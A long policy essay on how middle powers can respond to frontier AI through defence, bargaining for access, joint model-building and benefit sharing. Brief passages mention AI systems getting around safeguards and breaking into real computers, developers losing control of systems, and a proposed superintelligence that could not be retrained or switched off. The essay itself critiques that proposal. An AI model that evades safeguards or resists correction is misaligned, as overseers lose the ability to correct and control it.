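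Other defences may only move the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group attacks 100 Canadian hospitals a year and breaks into 10. Canada then improves its defences so that only 2 attacks in 100 succeed. If the group keeps attacking Canadian hospitals, there are 8 fewer break-ins a year worldwide. If it moves to a country where 15 attacks in 100 succeed, there are 5 more than before, although Canada has none. Criminals who can choose targets anywhere have good reason to look for the weakest. Oladimeji, replying to Leicht's argument in a forum comment, points out that Leicht is writing about countries with functioning institutions and real technical capacity. Displaced attacks are most likely to go to countries that lack them.

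Screening DNA orders has a similar weakness, since a buyer turned away by a German company can try a seller in another country, and a pandemic that started there would still reach Germany. Even a German government that cared only about Germans would therefore want every other country to screen orders too. That requires the kind of international agreement that Leicht advises safety advocates not to rely on.

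Adoption also affects how fast companies develop AI. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht notes that if much of the world slowed the spread of AI, developers would attract less ambitious investment. The reverse should also hold, so a middle power that buys much more American AI helps pay for the next model. For anyone who thinks frontier AI is already advancing too fast, this is a reason against putting deployment first. Faster military adoption, as proposed in the RUSI paper, might deter an attack or might alarm neighbours into buying more weapons.

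Deployment policy also can't address some dangers. A rule about how hospitals or banks use AI would not have covered the agent in the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was still training and testing the model. If a developer lost control of a far more capable system, well-defended networks might delay the harm, but no country could expect to be safe alone. Advocates of global oversight can therefore argue that even a small chance of preventing such a disaster is worth more than a likely improvement at home. Leicht anticipates this argument and answers that the economic and strategic problems are themselves of the utmost importance, and that pursuing the unlikely goal uses up money and credibility needed to solve them. His answer is convincing if middle powers have practically no influence over developers, but much less so if they have a little.

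### Whether the Call for Control proves him wrong

In January Leicht wrote that nobody had made much progress in persuading smaller governments to treat extinction risk as their main national priority. He thought these governments were too stretched to take on global missions. Eight months later, 22 leaders signed the Call for Control.

Merz, Carney and Albanese all found it politically possible to ask for independent testing and a new international institution, which counts against part of Leicht's view. He had expected public attention to make such efforts harder, but here it seems to have helped, since the President of the Republic of Finland's text cites recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and breaking into real computers. The safety movement's bad reputation, if it has one, didn't stop these leaders either. Støre told Norwegian media that he acted because representatives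 of AI companies were themselves worried, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

But the leaders gave up very little by signing a non-binding statement. Leicht claimed that governments would not sacrifice national interests for a global cause, and the Call didn't require them to. It mentions AI's potential to strengthen their economies, and its condition about access to AI's benefits serves the national interests of poorer signatories. The Call is not evidence against his more important claim, that outsiders can't influence Washington. Two days before the launch, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post.

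Australia's planned safety duties are a better test, because they would place a real burden on American developers and perhaps on Australian users. The government proposed them after a breach of its own website, so it can present them as protection for Australians, which is how Leicht thinks governments should justify AI policy. But he expects rules like these, which target AI development, to fail. If American pressure weakens the bill before it reaches parliament, his pessimism about rules imposed on developers from abroad will look much more justified.

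## The case for securing access by bargaining or by building together

A country that puts deployment first still needs a seller for its AI, and the cut-off of Anthropic's best model in June 2026 showed that Washington can block sales. In August, South Korea's vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, cited export controls as a reason to have a strong national model, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

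There are two main ways to rely less on American goodwill. A government can trade something the United States needs for guaranteed access, or several countries can pool their money and build models and data centres themselves.

### What middle powers could trade

Tom Davidson's plan for Forethought relies on the rivalry between the superpowers. He thinks it is unclear whether the United States or China will build superintelligence first, or which would win the industrial boom he expects to follow. The United States therefore needs its allies' chips, factories and diplomatic support. In return, he says, the allies should insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. This first stage of his plan aims to keep as much of the allies' economic and military weight as possible while AI advances.

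Some of his proposals target AI companies. A country could offer a developer a secure data centre on its soil in return for guaranteed access. It could use so much American AI that losing its business would hurt the developers. Once the developers list on the stock market, it could buy large stakes in exchange for promises of access. The companies would benefit from these deals, but a company can't keep its promise if its government forbids the sale. These deals would help mainly by giving the companies a reason to lobby Washington on foreigners' behalf.

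Davidson's other proposals are aimed at Washington itself. Middle powers could support American foreign policy and build a relationship with China so that they have an alternative to the United States. He thinks the second is essential because a country with no alternative can only plead. Using that relationship as leverage ultimately means threatening to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead of the United States, which he concedes is far outside what politicians now consider.

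Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, an opinion piece by the investor Anirudh Suri, suggests a milder threat. A bloc such as India, France and Japan could switch to open-weight models, or to European processors based on RISC-V, a free standard for chip design. Governments could carry out this threat more easily, but doing so would harm the United States less.

The United States may try to stop countries from turning to China as an alternative. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell 35 governments that membership of Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target was an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined both this organisation and Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether anyone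 would send the letter. If it became policy, a country that sought Chinese support as a fallback could lose the American supplies it was trying to protect.

### Who keeps the surplus from AI

Davidson hopes that access alone might keep other countries economically relevant indefinitely. He argues that AI creates little value by itself, because it has to be combined with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, business relationships and trusted brands. If several developers sell similar models, competition should keep prices down and leave the owners of these other inputs with most of the surplus, the value AI creates beyond the cost of supplying it. Most of these inputs are outside the United States, so much of the surplus should be too.

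Suppose an American AI system is worth $10 million a year to a German machine-tool factory and costs $1 million to supply. The surplus is $9 million. If three developers compete for the contract, they might push the price down to $2 million. The supplier then keeps $1 million of the surplus, and the factory's owners, staff and customers keep $8 million. But if only one developer has a good enough system, it might charge $8 million, keep $7 million of the surplus and leave the factory's owners, staff and customers $2 million.

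The same reasoning can be used to estimate roughly how much of the surplus would go to people outside the United States. If *k* is the share of the surplus that goes to American AI suppliers, and *f* is the share of the other inputs located abroad, then foreigners receive (1 − *k*) × *f*. The United States produces about 26% of world GDP, so 74% is a crude guess for *f*. Foreigners would then receive about 66% of the surplus at the competitive price in the German example, and about 16% at the monopoly price. In both cases, China would take nearly a quarter of the foreign share.

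Competition between developers therefore matters a lot, and a government that cares about its share has a reason to oppose mergers and exclusive deals. The argument is much stronger for today's AI than for superintelligence. A superintelligence with good robots could supply two of the inputs on Davidson's list, physical labour and expert knowledge. It could also help American companies build new factories at home, which would reduce *f*. Davidson's default forecast, that the United States ends up producing 99% of world GDP, would leave very little surplus abroad. He recommends investing in factories, robots, batteries and solar panels partly because these should stay useful for longer.

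A country's share also doesn't show who gets it within the country. If the German factory replaces half its staff, its owners may gain while most of its former workers lose.

### The deal the United Arab Emirates made

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries in trading for access. It is Chatham House's main example of alignment, in which a country commits to one superpower's AI ecosystem in return for better treatment. The Emirates gave up the aim of full technological independence. They offered capital, energy and a useful location, and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, about as much power as Belfield expects the largest possible training run to need in 2030.

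The Emirates also gave up some of their ability to turn to China, an alternative Davidson wants middle powers to keep. To get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024, G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, first agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems.

Chatham House considers the Emirates a valued partner to the United States, because their investments help it keep its lead. But it warns that alignment with the United States is "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able". A junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to accept standards it dislikes. Chatham House recommends a written agreement on what each side owes and when either may suspend it, along with enough local engineers to run other systems if the deal fails. The Emirates signed the Call for Control, so alignment hasn't so far stopped them from having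 their own views on AI safety.

Few countries could copy this deal. The Emirates have very large state investment funds and cheap energy, and their rulers can approve a large project without much opposition. Chile or Britain would have less to offer. As more countries compete to host American data centres, each will probably get worse terms, which is the danger Carney described in Davos.

### A superintelligence built to refuse

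Access might not be enough to keep middle powers influential. In the second stage of his plan, Davidson wants them to use whatever influence they have left to demand a pause or slowdown. He expects the United States to refuse if it thinks the risk of losing control of AI is low, so he also wants middle powers to demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gives the order.

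In the optimistic case, the United States gives up very little. It can still defend itself and become as rich as it likes. Other countries fall behind economically, but their citizens could be much richer than today and live without American interference. In return, these countries cooperate with the United States and don't threaten its data centres.

Davidson also sets out the pessimistic case, which seems stronger. The restriction would have to survive any attempt by a future American government to remove it, whether by retraining the system, switching it off, building a more powerful one or bombing the computers it runs on. So the United States would have to permanently hand political and military power to an AI. Inspectors would also need to show that no combination of people and other AI systems could overcome it. Davidson says this is closer to predicting who would win a civil war than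 to checking a technical property.

If nobody can retrain the system, nobody can correct its mistakes either. A superintelligence that had learned a slightly wrong idea of sovereignty might enforce it forever, against the middle powers as well as the United States.

Davidson thinks the realistic path is gradual, and his nearer-term demands are much easier to support. Allies could ask the United States to publish the documents that describe how its government's AI systems should behave, and to build military AI that obeys international law. Neither demand requires the United States to give up control of anything. Davidson wants allies to start now, because they will have less leverage as the American lead grows.

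### Two plans for building together

ECFR, a European think tank, wants the EU to start a club with countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would run joint research programmes to find cheaper ways to reach the frontier, on the theory that today's methods may be approaching their limits. They would also share computing power. For instance, a Canadian company could pay to use a European data centre, and Europeans could use Canada's public computers. The club would begin with development and leave regulation for later, because ECFR finds most middle powers are more interested in innovation.

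Brookings proposes a less ambitious approach called "modular sovereignty". Countries would pool what requires scale, such as large training runs, computing power, testing and some datasets, but each would decide how to apply the results. They would keep buying from American suppliers and use Chinese open-weight models where these are safe and cheap. The aim is to have enough alternatives that no single supplier can coerce a country.

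The Brookings plan concentrates on industrial AI and robotics. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so rather than compete on price, the plan focuses on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where buyers may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is.

Governments could pay for much of this as customers. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. If they committed 1% of that to jointly developed AI, they would spend €20 billion a year, twice the total public money on offer for the EU's new data centres. Firms could borrow against such contracts, and no parliament would have to approve a new tax. But public buyers would have to use systems that may be worse than American ones, and trade rules limit how far they can favour particular suppliers.

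### What three programmes have built so far

Japan, South Korea and the EU have each started a large programme. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, or about $1.9 billion a day. The table compares the programmes with that figure.

| Programme | Planned money | Planned chips | Equivalent in US company spending |
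|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra, Japan | about $6 billion | about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin | 3 days |
| Frontier AI project, South Korea | $3.5 billion of public money, about $7 billion with matching private funds | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin | 4 days |
| AI gigafactories, EU | €30 billion (about $35 billion), two-thirds of it private | up to 100,000 per site | 18 days |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the American companies also spend on ordinary cloud services and running AI for customers. On the other hand, the three programmes spread their money over several years.

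Noetra is a company that Sony, SoftBank, NEC, Honda and 40 other investors formed to build AI for robots. The budget in the table comes from *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan* (Stan, 2026). NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) says the company plans a model that handles text, images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. Its own data centre should open in June 2028. Asia Today's *日, 美·유럽과 '로봇 두뇌' 개발…제조업AI 승부수* reports that researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, Carnegie Mellon and the Canadian institute Mila will take part, and that the Japanese government will decide each year whether to continue its support. Brookings suggests Noetra as the starting point for a wider coalition, and it fits that plan well because Japan has many factories where it can test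 robots and collect data.

South Korea has already changed course once. In June 2025 it launched a contest between five teams to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). OhmyNews reports that by August 2026 the best Korean model scored 47 on an index that combines many tests, 16 points behind the world leader. That is about 75% of the leader's score, though index points aren't a true measure of capability. The gap had been 19 points at the previous evaluation, and the Korean models beat the main European and Canadian ones. Each team had about 768 Nvidia B200 chips from the government, very few by American standards.

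The judges also weighed expert and user ratings, and eliminated the team behind Motif 3, the best-performing model from any country other than the United States and China. Officials had concluded that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had changed the competition. The new frontier project will therefore pool companies' resources instead of making them compete. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state will take equity, so the public shares any returns, and that the project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models. In December parliament passed a science budget with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B*. This is close to the 4.7 trillion won planned for the project, but the two sums may not cover the same things.

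The older contest continues and now focuses on particular industries. Critics interviewed in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) think the two programmes may duplicate each other. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", so anyone running a project that aims at the frontier needs to specify which one.

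The EU plans to spend more but has achieved less so far. The European Commission first announced its AI gigafactories, which are large data centres for training and running AI, in February 2025, and opened bidding for up to seven of them in July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that four smaller sites can each receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase, and three larger ones up to €200 million each. Together, these grants would use up to €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have yet to agree, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. Member states would match the EU money.

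Organisers have postponed the deadline for the larger sites from 12 November to 3 December and then to 30 December, the date given in El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the November delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for it so they could arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

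Weak demand may be a bigger problem than the delay. According to Fakti's summary of an investigation by the site Reporter, industry experts say few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The rules require an even split between training models and running them, but the experts estimate that demand is about 30% for training and 70% for running. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics. It also describes a bid by a new consortium that would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, a small example of the pooling that ECFR wants.

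All three programmes plan to run on American chips. The Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm after a trade deal with Washington, so even Europe's attempt to build for itself started with a bargain. Brookings warns that Washington could respond to a middle-power coalition by attaching conditions to chip licences. The coalition could stockpile chips and support Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which would reduce the shortfall but not eliminate it. Building therefore gives these countries more control over their models than over the chips that run them.

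### CERN or Airbus

Advocates of pooling usually cite CERN or Airbus, both European successes. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954. Its members pay according to their national income, share the machines and publish the results. Airbus, which European companies and governments set up in 1970, sells aircraft and keeps its designs private.

A CERN for AI would suit ECFR's search for new methods. Such research needs patient funding and talented people more than customers, and governments could share it fairly easily because they wouldn't have to decide which country gets the factory. But publishing the results would also help American companies, which have far more computing power and could probably exploit a new method faster than the laboratory that found it.

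Brookings prefers the Airbus model because it made a company responsible for delivering a product. Airbus also had capital and airlines that placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud infrastructure, had a standards association and little money, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. To avoid that outcome, Brookings would give members rights in proportion to their contributions and require a supermajority for major spending decisions, so that no single country could block them.

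Airbus also had time to catch up. It did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003, and an airliner design can sell for decades. An AI model may be out of date within months, so an AI Airbus would have to raise money for the next model before it had earned much from the last one. This is less of a problem in robotics, where factories replace equipment slowly and data from real machines stays useful.

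Reaching the frontier would be expensive under either model. Leicht estimates a cost of $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is about 18% of what the five American companies are spending in 2026. Brookings thinks that even its narrower industrial programme would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources could supply tens of billions.

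### What countries outside the deal would get

While chips are scarce, access guarantees may hurt countries that don't have them. Suppose customers want 120 units of a model's capacity and the developer can supply only 100. If the developer treats everyone equally, each customer gets 83% of what it wants. If customers with guarantees get all 60 units they want, the others get only 40 of the 60 they want, or 67%. Countries with less to trade then bear the whole shortage.

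The second stage of Davidson's plan could be much better for outsiders. A superintelligence that refused to attack any state would protect Malawi as well as Japan, without Malawi having to offer anything. But the allies would do the bargaining and could settle for a system that protects only them, so poorer countries would have to rely on their goodwill.

Building can help outsiders sooner if the results are open. The best Korean model has open weights, so a Kenyan university can already adapt it without permission from Seoul or Washington. Noetra's models will be available to Japanese companies, and Noetra promises to release them externally in stages. ECFR's club would also share its AI with poorer countries. But under the Brookings plan's contribution rule, a country with no money, technology or energy to contribute would have no right to the shared infrastructure.

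### Whether another frontier developer would add to the race

A new developer matters most to the leading companies if it comes close to catching them. The programmes in Japan, South Korea and Europe are probably too small to make OpenAI or Anthropic hurry, and Noetra is working mainly on robots. But a $500 billion consortium that came within a few months of the frontier would give the leaders another rival to fear and add another possible source of a dangerous release.

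ECFR's proposed search for cheaper methods could add to the danger even if the club never reached the frontier. A method that cut training costs tenfold would let many more groups build powerful models and would weaken any inspections based on counting chips. Some of this research would still help everyone, such as methods that make robots safer or models easier to test. But a club that postpones regulation seems badly placed to decide which results to publish.

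Shared ownership could make a developer more careful. Governments could require it to admit outside evaluators and report incidents from the start, and the countries behind the Call for Control would have a large data centre to try out inspections in. They could also agree to stop a training run without needing Washington's permission. But they would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to catch up, and might be reluctant to delay a release that could justify the cost.

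Bargaining can speed up existing AI developers, even though it creates no new ones, because Davidson's plan would give American companies more customers, investment and places to build. Allies could reduce this by asking for safeguards along with access. For example, they could offer a data-centre site only if the models trained there are independently tested. But a country competing with its neighbours for the same data centre will find it hard to insist on such a condition.

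## The case for sharing AI with the rest of the world

Malawi has no chip factories, frontier models or large state funds, so it has little to offer Washington and could not join a $500 billion consortium. Many countries are closer to Malawi's position than to Japan's. Supporters of benefit sharing think AI companies and richer states owe these countries more than the chance to buy AI on the seller's terms. Benefit sharing means deliberately giving other countries access to AI, the capacity to use it, or part of the income from it. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) contrasts it with the passive spread of AI through markets.

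### What these countries are asking for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres mostly calls for funding. He told the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). African governments had proposed a much larger fund, the $60 billion Africa AI Fund, in their declaration at a summit in Kigali in April 2025.

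Anirudh Suri, the investor who wrote the Hindustan Times piece on switching to open models, proposes that a bloc of middle powers open its markets only to AI companies that build data centres locally, share their models' weights and train local engineers. He warns of "AI colonialism" if countries like India don't act together.

The Latin American argument in Guilherme Schneider's *Caught in the AI crossfire*, published in Modern Diplomacy, is more about control. Schneider imagines a government that buys cameras, facial recognition and crime-prediction software from a foreign consortium on generous credit. When residents ask how often the system accuses the wrong person, officials say the code is a trade secret. If the government objects, it risks losing the financing and future updates. Schneider also fears that poorer countries will end up labelling data for low pay or hosting data centres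 they have no say over.

In Schneider's view, cheap access could make things worse by increasing a country's dependence. India also has more bargaining power than Malawi. A company might share its model weights to reach India's 1.4 billion people, but probably not to reach Malawi's 22 million, so a deal that satisfies India could leave the poorest countries no better off.

### Fairness, stability and consent

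*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. It contrasts two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. Volvo let other carmakers use its 1959 seat-belt design without paying royalties.

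Advocates of sharing advanced AI with the rest of the world give five reasons. Technology is often the best available way to meet people's basic rights. It can do enormous good, which exclusive control would waste. Nobody chooses the country they are born in. Inventors rely on knowledge that people all over the world have built up. And the rules of the world economy are partly to blame for global inequality.

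The case for sharing AI has some basis in international agreements. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Latin American delegates championed it because they thought economic development required access to science.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the human-rights argument loses its force once people's basic needs are met, and that it is unclear who has to pay. They also doubt that most people need AI yet to secure their basic rights. So a Malawian clinic may have a good claim to a tool that detects tuberculosis early, but a much weaker one to the newest coding agent. The argument from shared knowledge applies to both, though it doesn't determine how large anyone's share should be.

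The argument from stability starts with jobs. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that AI could take over the labour-intensive work in which poorer countries now have an advantage. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, has spoken of a "Second Great Divergence", after the one during the Industrial Revolution. Leicht's fear that uneven access could start wars applies mostly to countries with the means to attack. Malawi is more likely to spread harm by accident, for example if its health service misses the start of an epidemic. Countries that share tools for spotting outbreaks or fixing software are therefore partly protecting themselves. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit would hurt both.

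Sharing AI could also help win other countries' consent to rules on it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the main international efforts to govern AI. But rules on DNA orders or chip smuggling work only if nearly every country applies them. A government that had no say in a rule and gets nothing from it can refuse to sign, or sign and not enforce it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) therefore lists benefit sharing among the incentives for joining a safety treaty. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly suggests that the US government offer money or monitored access to private models in return for agreements.

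India shows why consent could be valuable. It did not sign the Call for Control, and the coalition against superintelligence could hardly pass its population test without India. It is unknown whether an offer of AI would change India's position.

The arguments from fairness and consent lead to different policies. If donors share AI to get other countries to sign an agreement, most of the benefits will go to countries whose signatures matter, and donors can stop sharing once those countries have signed. But if people have a moral claim to benefit from AI, people in Malawi have that claim regardless of what their country can do in return.

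Lower prices don't help the third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access, and the newest AI capabilities may stay expensive. Dennis and colleagues still take seriously the possibility that markets will provide most of the access anyway, since people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models and prices keep falling. They calculate that moderate monthly use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 in early 2025, equal to 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. If the price of the same capability fell tenfold, these shares would fall to about 1% and 2%.

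### Five forms of sharing

| Form | Who pays | What the recipient controls | What the provider can withdraw | What a middle power could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap use of models | Developers, through lower prices, or governments, through subsidies | Only how it uses the service | All access, at any time | Subsidies, or discounts for poorer countries in its own access deals |
| Open weights | The developer pays for training and the recipient for running the model | Its copy, including any changes it makes | Future versions | Its own open models |
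| Compute | Governments, development banks, donors or cloud companies | What it runs, within the provider's rules | Cloud access at once; repairs and new chips if the recipient owns the hardware | Data-centre time, electricity or chips |
| Skills and language data | Governments, universities and foundations | The data, and the trained people who stay | Future grants | Scholarships, research jobs and help with collecting data |
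| A share of income | AI companies, their shareholders or taxpayers | How it spends the money | Future payments | Aid, or dividends from state investment funds |

Cheap access is the quickest form of sharing to arrange. In January 2025 ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income in low-income countries. Netflix and Microsoft already charge less in poorer countries because doing so is profitable. If serving a subscriber cost OpenAI $4 a month, a $5 subscription in Malawi would make a small profit, but only if OpenAI had spare chips. While chips are scarce, each $5 customer may displace one who would pay $20. Customers in rich countries could also disguise their location to get the lower price. Public subsidies have been tiny so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US export bank authorised nearly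 $8 million to help other countries buy American AI.

Once a country has downloaded a model's open weights, it can keep using the model even if the developer withdraws access. India's national AI programme relies on open weights to build local applications. But running a model for a whole health service also requires chips, and few of these are outside the United States and China.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could pool compute, as they pool equipment at CERN, or subsidise cloud services. Donors like cloud services because they are easy to adjust or end, but this also makes them risky for recipients. Suri proposes a "Common Compute Reserve" for start-ups and researchers inside his bloc, and the bloc's members could set aside part of the reserve for outsiders. If the EU reserved 5% of one 100,000-chip gigafactory for African universities, they would have 5,000 chips, half as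 many as South Korea plans for its whole frontier project.

Chips are not much use without people and data. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) reports the Gates Foundation's finding that leading speech-recognition systems have error rates below 6% in English and above 60% in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria. A nurse can't dictate notes to a system that makes so many errors, however little it costs. Canada's Cohere has helped by collecting public training data in dozens of neglected languages through its Aya project. Trained people are harder to keep than data. A 2022 estimate cited by Dennis and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

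Such work is slow. Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026) describes a white paper, partly from the Emirates Foundation, in which countries progress from access to adoption, adaptation, creation and governance. The white paper says that the institutions needed for this progress take about a decade to build, while most grants last one to three years. A middle power might therefore do more good by promising a Nigerian language laboratory ten years of salaries than by donating chips.

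Income is the most flexible thing to share, since a government can spend it on AI or on clean water. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit now to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Suppose a company had promised 20% of its profits above 1% of world GDP (about $1.17 trillion) and made a profit of $1.5 trillion in a year. It would owe $66 billion, which is about $8 for each person on Earth, or about $94 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. That would help, but only if the company became far more profitable than any today and kept its promise. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but later abandoned the cap to attract investors.

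Middle powers can start sharing the gains from AI before any windfall arrives. Norway's state fund owns large stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft, so Norway could set aside some of its AI gains for poorer countries without asking either company. Its government would still need to persuade Norwegians, and governments usually find it difficult to win public support for giving money abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries gave more than the UN target of 0.7% of national income in aid.

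These forms work best together, but some countries need basic infrastructure first. In 2023, only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online. For a village without electricity, a power line is probably the most useful step toward benefiting from AI.

### What the India summit and the UN have committed

India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the fourth in a series that began in Britain, and the first in a developing country. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that many hoped the summit would show middle powers how to stop American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits.

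The declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has the support of 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Its endorsers "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which they describe as voluntary and non-binding. They use similar words for a collection of successful AI applications that others can copy, a shared set of tools for making AI trustworthy, a network of scientific institutions and principles for retraining workers. The declaration includes no commitment of money or computing power. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) also found no accountability mechanisms in it.

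That probably explains why the United States and China endorsed it, although neither signed the Call for Control. African support was weaker than one might expect. The ministry lists only 12 of the continent's 54 countries, and omits Nigeria and South Africa.

According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed*, one of the two voluntary commitments AI companies made is to produce evidence for policymakers on how people use AI. This may be useful, but it doesn't give anyone access to AI. The large sums announced at the summit were commercial investments, mostly in India. Google spoke of a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and the Adani group spoke of investing $100 billion by 2035. India may gain jobs and tax revenue from these investments, but other developing countries will benefit only if some of the capacity serves them.

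At the summit Guterres proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. His target was $3 billion, which donors had not yet given. That is about $2 for each person in Africa, and less than the five largest American cloud and AI spenders invest in two days.

Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reported in October that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme were starting work in five countries under their AI 10 Billion Initiative, though they were still trying to raise the money. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners made a smaller commitment of £80 million to AI for development in Africa.

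UN efforts have also produced new forums and statements, but these don't give a health ministry the means to run a model. China's Fudan University announced in July that a UN-promoted network for building AI capacity had started in Geneva, around the time of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, from November's UN climate conference, recognises that developing countries need computing power, finance and skills but creates "no new obligations". Meanwhile, Mills (2026) reports in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* that China is courting some of the same governments with its own AI cooperation organisation.

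### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the usual precedent for offering access to a technology in exchange for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament.

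The restraint has held up better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Access to peaceful technology is only part of the reason. West Germany and Japan also had American protection, which probably mattered more to them than help with reactors.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not say how much technology anyone must share. The IAEA helps about 150 countries and territories use nuclear technology for purposes such as radiotherapy and crop breeding, but the main fund for this help relies on voluntary contributions of roughly €100 million a year. Only about 30 countries have nuclear power. Because the five recognised nuclear states still have their weapons, many other members feel that they kept their side of the bargain and the nuclear powers did not.

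India's experience shows two ways such a bargain can fail. Canada, a middle power, helped India become a nuclear state by supplying a research reactor for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in the nuclear device it tested in 1974. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers, at Washington's urging, agreed to sell India civilian technology even though it had never joined the treaty. This gave India many of the treaty's benefits without requiring it to accept the main restriction.

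An AI version of the nuclear bargain would have further problems. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring it, but the same model that repairs a hospital's software may also be able to break into it. Malawi also has little restraint to offer, since nobody expects it to train a frontier model. It could promise to screen DNA orders, report incidents or refuse to host unregulated data centres. These promises have some value, but probably less than India's, so a bargain based only on restraint would again favour the larger countries.

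### What COVAX delivered

COVAX was a more direct attempt to share a scarce technology. In 2020 the World Health Organization and two vaccine bodies, Gavi and CEPI, set it up to buy Covid-19 vaccines jointly and distribute them fairly. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021.

COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, 11 weeks after Britain began vaccinating. It delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it met less than half of its target on time. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories. Gavi credits it with preventing about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. In the 92 countries eligible for donor-funded doses, an average of 57% of people had completed their initial vaccinations, compared with 67% worldwide.

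This was a large achievement, but it came too late for many people. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers before COVAX had much money. COVAX also depended heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the Indian government restricted vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX resumed only in November.

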